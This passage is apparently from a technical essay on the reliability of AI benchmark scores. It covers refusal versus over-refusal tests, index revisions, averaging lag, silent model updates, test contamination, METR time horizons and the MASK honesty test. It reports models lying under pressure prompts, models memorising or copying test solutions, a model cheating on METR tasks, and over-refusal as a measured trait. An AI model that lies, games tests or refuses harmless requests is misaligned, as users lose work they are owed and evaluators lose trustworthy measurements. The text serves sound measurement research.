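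Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked how well tests agree by running 53 models on 56 of them. They grouped the tests by the property that each claims to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They then asked whether tests of the same property rank models similarly, and whether they agree with each other more than with tests of other properties. They left eight tests out of the main analysis, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems. (TecnoAndroid reports the work as a Stanford study. Four of the eleven researchers are at Stanford, and the first author is at the University of Michigan.)

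Desai and colleagues found that tests of the same capability generally agreed, but tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with each other. Only summarisation tests agreed less with the rest. Changing the weights in an average of capability tests therefore has fairly little effect, at least on the broad order of models, but the results give little reason to label one part of the average "reasoning" and another "knowledge". The analysis did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises all scores together, so distinct skills might still appear in one that did.

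Rankings from safety tests agreed much less. Correlations between rankings on tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content were often near zero or negative. Changing the weights in an average of such tests can therefore greatly change the order of the models.

The clearest conflict was between refusal and *over-refusal*, the tendency to reject harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on refusal tests and 0% on over-refusal tests, so its average would be 50% with equal weights and 80% if refusal had 80% of the weight. The weights in a safety index therefore reflect a judgement about how cautious a model should be.

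Weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. A property like bias may also have several parts, and each test may measure a different one. In that case an average can still be useful, but somebody has to decide how much each part matters.

Tests can also produce similar rankings because they score responses in the same way. Across tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared property and a shared format both predicted similar rankings, but format was about twice as strong a predictor. Tests in which a judge model grades free responses mostly formed a separate group. If an index contains many such tests, weighting by test also gives a large weight to whatever the judge models score highly.

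Some tests correlate more strongly with tests of a different trait than with tests of the trait they are meant to measure. BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both errors lower the score equally. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, with a difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to TecnoAndroid, Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, also said that a biased system would pass if it were clever enough to recognise the trap. Including BBQ accuracy in a safety average may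 therefore reward capable models a second time for their capability.

### Revising a composite index

Operators of composite indices replace tests that have become too easy, and each replacement changes the weights. A test that leaves goes to a weight of zero, and a new one rises from zero. If the old weights are $w_t$ and the new ones $w'_t$, a system's score changes by

$$\sum_t (w'_t-w_t)\,x_t,$$

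even if the system itself is exactly the same.

Suppose an unchanged system X scores 61 on the old version of an index and 53 on the new one. The revision caused the eight-point drop. A newer system that scores 58 on the new version is five points ahead of X, but would seem three points behind to anyone who compared it with X's old score.

A revision affects each system differently, so subtracting eight points from every old score would not fix such comparisons. Suppose the index gives equal weight to four tests, and the revision replaces the first with a harder one.

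| | Old first test | New first test | Other three tests | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 94% | 62% | 60%, 50%, 40% | 61 | 53 |
| System Y | 93% | 73% | 58%, 48%, 37% | 59 | 54 |

X falls by eight points and Y by five, so Y overtakes X. Y does better on the new first test, whereas the old one hardly distinguished the two systems. Whether the new order is an improvement depends again on the target. It is an improvement if the new test covers something that users need and that the old test had stopped measuring.

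A latent-trait index reduces this problem because replacing an easy test with a harder one doesn't necessarily lower a model's estimated capability. But new results still change the tests' estimated difficulties and slopes, which can change the estimated capabilities of models that nobody has retested. If the new tests also cover a different skill, they change what the single capability estimate measures.

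An operator can keep old and new systems comparable by running the older systems on the new tests and publishing every system's score under the new version. If it also publishes the scores on each test, readers can choose weights that suit their purpose.

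## Can averaging make a reported trend drift from the real one?

Revising a composite index changes the scores of systems that have not changed. Even when the tests and their weights stay the same, a reported trend drifts from the real one whenever the bias in the scores changes between dates.

### When a bias cancels

Let $T(t)$ be the target at date $t$, $A(t)$ the reported average and $b(t)$ its bias. The expected change in the average between two dates is

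$$E[A(t_2)]-E[A(t_1)]=\bigl[T(t_2)-T(t_1)\bigr]+\bigl[b(t_2)-b(t_1)\bigr].$$

If the bias is the same at both dates, the last bracket is zero and the reported change is right on average, however wrong the two scores are.

A bias can change because time passes or because systems improve. If the bias depends only on ability $T$, the reported rate of progress is the real rate times $1+b'(T)$, where $b'(T)$ is the change in bias for each point of real improvement. The crashing reservation tool removes a tenth of every score, so $b'(T)=-0.1$ and the agent's reported progress is 90% of its real progress.

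A bias doesn't change a trend if it stays constant on the scale used to measure that trend. METR describes the growth of its time horizons by their doubling time, which stays the same if every horizon is 30% too long, even though the error in hours grows as the horizons get longer.

### The lag of a moving average

Suppose an airline keeps improving its agent, tests it continuously and reports the average score over the past six months. The average run is then three months old. If the agent improves by 2 points a month, the reported score is 6 points below the agent's current score.

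To derive the general formula, let $g$ be the current rate of progress in points a month and $c$ the amount by which that rate rises each month. The score $a$ months ago was $T(t)-ga+ca^2/2$. Averaging this over a window of $W$ months gives a shortfall of

$$T(t)-\frac{1}{W}\int_0^W T(t-a)\,da=\frac{gW}{2}-\frac{cW^2}{6}.$$

When progress is steady, $c$ is zero and the shortfall is $gW/2$ at every date, so the reported trend has the same slope as the real one. If progress speeds up steadily, the shortfall grows by $cW/2$ points each month.

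Suppose the agent's progress jumps from 2 to 4 points a month. Over the next six months, the agent gains 24 points but the reported average rises by only 18, so the shortfall widens from 6 points to 12. If progress stops instead, the reported average still rises by 6 points over the next six months.

*Exponential weighting* gives recent results more weight. With one test a month and a new result $x_t$, the updated average is

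$$A_t=\lambda x_t+(1-\lambda)A_{t-1}.$$

The shortfall under steady progress is $g(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. If each monthly result has a standard error of $s$, the average has a standard error of $s\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore reduces the shortfall but increases the standard error.

A plain average of the last $k$ monthly results has a shortfall of $g(k-1)/2$ and a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$. For six monthly tests, the shortfall is 5 points instead of 6 because the newest result is up to date. Setting $\lambda=2/(k+1)$ gives the exponential average exactly the same shortfall and standard error. The table assumes that each monthly result has a standard error of 3 points, and its last two columns combine the shortfall and standard error into a typical total error.

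| Results averaged | Equivalent λ | Lag (months) | Standard error (points) | Total error at 2 points a month | Total error at 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 2.9 |

Averaging six months of results is worse than using the latest result alone when the agent improves quickly, but averaging three to six results cuts the error by about 40% when it improves slowly.

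Evaluators can remove most of the lag by dating the average to the middle of its window. If scores improve at a steady rate, a six-month average is an unbiased estimate of the score three months ago. Averaging causes no lag for a model version that never changes, because its old results are as good as its new ones.

### Changes behind a model's name

Users often access a model through a name that stays the same when the provider changes the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to such changes in 2023, when they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June (recounted in *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026). However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2023 study compared explicitly different versions, so the update was not a secret.

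Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied at the time that the results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. A model that can't recognise primes might answer "prime" to every question in one version and "not prime" in the next. On a list of mostly primes, its score would collapse even though its mathematical ability hadn't changed. The fall is real if the score is meant to measure the share of questions that users get answered correctly, but it is drift if the score is meant to measure ability.

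Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, takes a general requirement from psychological testing. Researchers may need to show that a test measures the same thing in two model versions before they interpret a difference between the versions as a difference in some trait.

Unannounced updates are harder to allow for. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented names that stay tied to one version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" has referred to several successive models since May 2024, though DeepSeek records such upgrades in its changelog. None of the nine published enough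 for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation.

This finding concerns disclosure, so it doesn't show how often models change. To look for actual changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply, and flagged a change when these shifted far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None were in the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself, and 34 were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

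Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a single step of further training, which might not affect any test score. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial difference in how the service split text into words. But a provider could also shorten a model's answers without affecting the first word. The count therefore shows that services change without notice, but not how much scores drift as a result.

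Repeating a fixed test is the direct way to check whether a reported trend has drifted from the real one. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), Tschisgale and Wulff gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers earned an average of 63% of the available marks, with no significant upward or downward trend.

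Tschisgale and Wulff also report daily and weekly cycles, which they say explain about 20% of the variance and move the score by up to 14 points from peak to trough. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times. The evidence for the cycles is weak. The analysis tested almost 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about four should pass by chance, and six passed. The published figures also imply that the ten-answer averages had a standard deviation of about 8.3 points, close to the 8.2 expected from chance alone. Spreading tests evenly over a week, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend, is still a simple precaution.

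Cummins-Mburu and colleagues repeatedly ran a broader test, GardenBench, which has about 100 short tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers. They tested 16 models from 17 to 31 August 2026, most of them daily. The order of the models changed from day to day, but no model steadily improved or declined. Many of these changes could be noise, since each model got only one attempt at each task per run. If the run variance is like that in the worked example with 400 items, the difference between two models' daily scores has a standard error of about four points. The average scores of the top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, were closer than that, at 73% and 72%.

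An unchanged average can also hide the effects of an update. *RADE* (2026) proposes running a permanent set of requests after every update and measuring the share whose outcome changes, such as from an answer to a refusal. If an update fixes 10% of items and breaks another 10%, the average stays the same but 20% of outcomes change. If the system's responses vary by chance, the evaluator needs to compare this share with the share that changes between two runs of the same version. With an 80% success rate on every item, two such runs differ on 32% of items on average.

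### Replaced judges and unreliable service

The scoring method can also change over time, and even a fixed one can distort a trend. Suppose a judge model accepts 95% of correct responses and 15% of incorrect ones. A system that is right 40% of the time then scores 47%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 79%, so the judge's errors reduce a 40-point gain to 32 points.

If the evaluator replaces this judge with one that accepts only 5% of incorrect responses, the weaker system's score falls from 47% to 41%, even though the system hasn't changed. Comparing its old score with the stronger system's new one shows a gain of 30 points, even less than before, although the new judge is better. If the new judge regrades the weaker system's stored responses, the gain is 36 points. Evaluators who keep old responses can therefore change judges and keep scores comparable by regrading those responses.

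Faults at API providers affect new models most, so the bias they cause fades as a model ages. Epoch AI considers these faults the biggest source of evaluation errors. If 5% of requests fail in a model's first week and count as wrong answers, a model that would otherwise score 80% scores 76%. On a retest a month later, its score rises four points only because the servers were repaired.

If evaluators test every model once, in its first week, each score is too low by a similar amount, so the trend is distorted less. Retesting only the older models would raise their scores and leave the newest one too low, so progress would seem to slow at the end of the series. Time limits also lower scores when servers are slow. GardenBench counts any response that takes more than five minutes as a failure, and Kimi K2.6 hit that limit 8% of the time.

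### Leaked items, faulty items and ceilings

Developers train language models on huge collections of public text, which may include a test's questions and answers. Evaluators call this *contamination*. Suppose a system remembers the solution to a share $\ell$ of the items, and a share $q$ of the items reject every solution except the remembered one. If the system can honestly solve a share $T$ of sound items, and the leaks and faults fall at random, its expected score is

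$$\ell+(1-\ell)(1-q)\,T.$$

Faulty items limit the maximum score and shrink differences between scores below it. Leaked items raise scores but also shrink differences, because a system can't improve on items it already answers correctly.

| Condition of the test | Score when $T$ = 60% | Score when $T$ = 80% | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults or leaks | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 |
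| 16% of items faulty | 50.4% | 67.2% | 16.8 |
| 16% faulty, 10% leaked at both dates | 55.4% | 70.5% | 15.1 |
| 16% faulty, 10% leaked by the second date only | 50.4% | 70.5% | 20.1 |

In the last row, the reported gain is almost exactly right, but only because the two errors happen to cancel. If ability had stayed at 60%, the new leaks alone would have produced a reported gain of five points.

Even on a perfect test, scores can't exceed 100%. Halving a system's error rate from 10% to 5% adds five points to its score, and halving it again adds only 2.5. A curve that flattens near 100% is therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed.

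A score can also stall well below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on that bug-fixing test rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems it audited. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the scoring code accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one problem required a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the scoring code checked for features missing from the description.

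If no honest solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only 2.7 more points. But some models passed problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. For one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

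OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. It gave GPT-5 the official fix and 15 turns to draw out anything the other model had memorized. Each of the three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and a separate judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on parts of the test. It doesn't show how many points this added to their scores, so the probe alone can't establish OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the test.

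OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its audit found about 30% of the tasks broken (27.4% by its automated review and 34.1% by its human reviewers). The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set that classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

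If the broken 30% of tasks had all rejected correct solutions, no model could have honestly scored more than 70%. Some of the broken tasks must therefore be passable, and OpenAI found some whose tests accept incomplete fixes. Models may pass others only by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

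The broken tasks found in the audit make up 30% of the test, so they can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, and at least 27 points came from sound tasks. Leaks may have inflated the gains on sound tasks too, but nobody has measured by how much.

### When rankings survive

Wrong scores can still put systems in the right order. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test images for years, which might have inflated their scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues retested the classifiers on new images collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the large ImageNet test, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones.

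Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on benchmarks, also argues that rankings can be reliable even when scores are not. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his work on what went wrong with benchmarks and why they drove progress anyway. The ranking stays correct if the reported score rises with ability in the same way for every system, even if all the scores are too high or too close together.

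That condition is less likely to hold for language models. ImageNet classifiers usually learned from the same training images, but language-model developers choose their own training text and rarely disclose it. If one model can solve 70% of the items and remembers none, it scores 70%. A weaker model that can solve 65% and remembers the answers to a fifth of the rest scores 72%. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that faulty items can also promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

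A correct ranking can show that each new model beat the last, but not how fast models are improving. A trend line also depends on the sizes of the gains, which leaks, faults and ceilings distort.

### METR's modelling fix

The calculation that turns results into a score can also introduce drift. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves it uses to estimate time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

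METR fits a separate curve for each model, with a slope $\beta$ that determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The best curve is the one under which the observed results are most likely. METR's program had instead been maximising

$$C\times(\text{weighted log-likelihood})-\beta^2,$$

with $C=10$. The last term is a penalty on steep slopes, a common technique called *regularisation* that stops a model from fitting noise too closely. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow. METR has since raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

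A shallow curve distorts the horizon most when the horizon is longer than most of the tasks. Suppose a strong model solves 88% of one-hour tasks, which is log odds of 2. If the log odds fall by 0.60 each time task length doubles, the curve reaches 50% at 10.1 hours. If the penalty reduces that slope to 0.55, the curve reaches 50% at 12.4 hours, so removing the penalty would cut the horizon by 19%. For a model that solves half of the one-hour tasks, the curve passes through 50% at one hour with either slope.

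For weak models, whose horizons are shorter than most of the tasks, the penalty had the opposite effect and made the horizons too short, so the old method exaggerated the growth from weak models to strong ones. But the effect on the long-run trend was small. If horizons double every four months, they double six times in two years. Lowering only the last value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling and changes the doubling time from 4.0 months to 4.2. Over a single four-month period, the same correction would remove a third of the reported progress.

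Other choices in the analysis also affect the strongest models most. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results gave a lower estimate because the model's few failures on easy tasks had been making the fitted curve shallow. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

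Errors in the task lengths probably add to the problem. METR estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of about three of a task's true length in 80% of cases. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be too long, just as the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

METR also added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons responded and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that removing the noise would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but would not substantially change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, the bias affected only the newest models and made recent progress look faster than it was.

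### How few tasks support the longest horizons

All these corrections matter more for the strongest models because few tasks are long enough to test them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours, and only five are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours to the chart.

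Because there are so few long tasks, the estimates depend heavily on which results are counted, as the treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating showed. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done well on five public tasks in AI research. For most other models, the change was within 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects noise in the estimate.

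The problem predates the current models. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's original data.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, another forum post, argues that the trend is clear over several years but hidden by noise over shorter periods. A rough calculation supports this. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are unrelated, the ratio of two horizons is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. At one doubling every four months, that is nearly six months of progress. Some of the error cancels, though, because METR gives every model the same tasks. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the main researchers behind the measure agrees that many people overstate its precision, although he still believes in the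 core results.

### Linking dates with common items

School examination boards face a similar problem, since they need new questions every year but want the marks to mean the same thing. They therefore repeat some questions, called *anchor items*, in each version of the test.

Suppose system X took the 2025 version of a test and system Y took the 2026 version. The two versions share a set of anchor items, but their other items differ.

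| | Anchor items | 2025 items | 2026 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 60% | 60% | 44% (estimated) |
| System Y | 70% | not tested | 55% |

Y does better than X on the anchor items, but comparing X's 60% on the 2025 items with Y's 55% on the 2026 items suggests a decline. The new items must therefore be harder. To estimate how X would do on them, the evaluator converts the percentages to log odds. Y leads X by 0.44 on the anchor items, and subtracting this from Y's log odds of 0.20 on the 2026 items gives −0.24 for X, or 44%. The real change is therefore a gain of about 11 points. This calculation assumes that the two sets of items test the same ability and separate strong systems from weak ones equally well.

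The anchor set has to be large. In the worked example with 400 items, the difference between two systems had a standard error of 2.4 points with one run per item. With 50 anchor items, the standard error would be 6.8 points, or 4.0 with ten runs per item. If evaluators replace part of the test every year, each new link adds its own error. After nine equally precise links, the chain's standard error is three times that of one link.

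Leaks are especially harmful in anchor items because evaluators reuse them. If Y would have scored only 65% on the anchor items without leaks, X's estimated score on the 2026 items rises to 50%, and the gain shrinks from 11 points to five. Evaluators can keep the anchor items private and check whether any have become easier much faster than the rest. This check would not detect a leak that affects all the anchor items equally, so *RADE's* advice to run a fresh set alongside the permanent one is also useful here.

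As with a revised index, running old systems on the current test also makes scores from different dates comparable, provided the systems still exist. Providers retire old versions, but anyone can keep a copy of a model with open weights. *The Moving Target* (2026), for example, runs the same trust tests on three generations of each of four open-source model lines.

An open model on the evaluator's own computers can also serve as a control. Its weights can't change, so if its average moves by more than chance would explain, something in the harness, the judge or the scoring has changed. The evaluator can then look for the cause, or subtract the control's change from the other systems' changes if the bias affects all systems equally. A local control would not reveal faults at an outside provider. It also can't correct a bias that depends on ability, such as a ceiling that the control is too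 weak to reach.

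## What is different about averaging honesty tests?

A capability test can check the airline agent's work against the reservation database. An honesty test also needs evidence of what the agent believed, because a false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie. That evidence can come only from the agent's other answers. If a test counted only false statements, systems would look more honest as they learned more facts, even if they lied as often as before.

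### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,500 examples built to separate lies from mistakes. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a realistic situation where a false statement would be useful. In separate conversations without pressure, the model gets the plain question three times, plus two related questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise the model counts as having no belief about that proposition.

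A judge model then identifies which version of the proposition each response asserts, and a program compares the pressured statement with the belief. If the two differ, the statement counts as a lie. A model that repeats a mistaken belief is inaccurate but honest. Few random guesses pass as beliefs, because a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no proposition would give five consistent answers only one time in 16.

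MASK does not check whether a model intends to deceive, because its scenarios are supposed to create that intention. As a partial check, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role after each response and asked whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or lying, which suggests that the model could recognise its own false statements. But an actor could also admit that a line in a play was false, so the check doesn't settle whether a false statement made in an assigned role is a lie.

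Whether a test counts role-play as dishonesty can change a model's score a lot. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 0.67%, but xAI had stopped counting responses in which the model was obviously playing a role. The fall from 27% to 0.67% therefore reflects both the new scoring rule and any change in the model. Scoring Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 under the same rule would show how much each contributed. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses the new rule for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and reports a rise from 0.67% to 1.90%.

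### Items on which a system has no belief

MASK's main score is the share of examples on which a model does not lie, so evasive responses and missing beliefs count in the model's favour. A commenter on the forum post *The MASK Benchmark* proposed leaving both out and dividing the number of honest responses by the total number of honest responses and lies. The table applies both scoring rules to four of the original paper's models.

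| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Main score | Honest ÷ (honest + lied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best main score although it was explicitly honest on fewer examples than any other model. The main score measures how often a model lies in these situations, but it is a poor guide to whether a model tells the truth when it knows it.

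Newer models score much higher. The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 private examples, is 96.3%, up from 96.1% in September 2025 on an earlier version of the page, Scale AI's *MASK*. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Scale Labs warns that unclear beliefs raise the score, and says evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25% to 35% of responses. A model in that range with a score of 96.3% would be explicitly honest on only 61% to 71% of the examples.

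Leaving out the items on which a system has no belief gives each system a different test, even though it seems fairer. Suppose a test covers 60 well-known facts and 40 obscure ones. Under pressure, a small system and a large one both lie on 10% of the well-known facts. The small system has no stable beliefs about the obscure facts, while the large one has stable beliefs about all of them and lies on 40%.

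| Treatment of items without a belief | Small system's lying rate | Large system's lying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not lying | 6% | 22% |
| Leave them out for the system that lacks the belief | 10% | 22% |
| Use only items on which both systems have a belief | 10% | 10% |

As with crashed runs, the exclusion matters because the missing items would have had different results from the rest. The first two rules make the large system look less honest, even though the two systems behave identically on the items where they can be compared. The third rule gives a fair comparison but leaves out the obscure facts, where the large system lies most.

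This may partly explain why, among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores (rank correlation −0.60). The relationship weakened but did not disappear when Ren and colleagues left out the items on which a model had no belief. Larger models may lie more about the same facts, or they may know additional facts that models are more likely to lie about. Comparing the models only on shared beliefs would help to distinguish these explanations. So would using the scenarios in which the prompt supplies the facts, which make up 27% of the private set and need no separate test of belief.

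### What judge errors do to a low lying rate

Let $\theta$ be the share of responses that are lies, $s$ the share of lies that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of honest responses that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

$$p=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta).$$

If a system lies 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest responses, the reported rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or about 4.7%. More runs only bring the average closer to 4.7%. About 62% of the flagged responses are honest, because honest responses far outnumber lies.

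This judge makes systems that lie less than 23% of the time look less honest than they are, and systems that lie more often look more honest. As with capability scores, its errors also make real improvements look smaller. If a system's lying rate falls from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied at least once, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate from 26.6% to 42.1%. Like pass^k, this measure magnifies scoring errors. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of honest responses independently, a system that never lied would have a measured lying rate of 26%.

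Evaluators often validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. For MASK, the automated labels agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. That figure does not separate missed lies from false flags, so evaluators can't use it to correct a score. When lies are rare, a useless judge can even have a higher agreement rate than a useful one. In the example with a 2% lying rate, the judge agrees with the correct labels 97% of the time, but a judge that never flags anything would agree 98% of the time.

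*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It is 0 for the judge that never flags anything and 0.52 for the other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of about 541,000 judgments, compared the two measures for 21 judge models. On the conversation test MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the comparisons without ties, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

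Repeating the judgments doesn't reveal these errors either. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but were strongly biased towards responses in one position. Qwen's bias was 0.19, meaning it favoured one position 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. The study set the temperature to zero, so high consistency was expected. These judges chose between two responses, so position bias has no direct counterpart when a judge checks a single response for lies. But a judge that misreads a certain style of honest response can be just as consistent.

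A judge's good results on another test are also weak evidence that it will judge an honesty test accurately. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. Evaluators therefore need to measure $s$ and $f$ on the responses from the honesty test itself.

### Correcting for the judge

If those two rates are known, the equation for $p$ can be solved for the true lying rate:

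$$\hat\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, (4.74% − 3%)/0.87 gives the true 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to judge models.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from responses that people have labelled. If the judge grades $n$ responses, and people separately label $m_1$ lies and $m_0$ honest responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

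$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

Testing more responses shrinks only the first term. When lies are rare, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate $f$, so labelling more honest responses helps most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes how to divide the labels between honest responses and lies.

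*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers were similar, for 65,704 pairs of comments. The model's error rates were estimated from only 164 pairs labelled by people. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so the estimated false-flag rate depends on just three errors. To include that uncertainty in its intervals, the study redrew both error rates 10,000 times, along with the sample of papers.

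The correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses in the example, and people label another 400 chosen at random, about eight of which are lies.

| Estimate of the 2% lying rate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | +2.7 | 0.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 0 | 1.0 |
| The 400 human labels alone | 0 | 0.7 |
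| PPI++ | about 0 | 0.6 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the 400 responses were lies. PPI++, a newer method, starts from that number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}}),$$

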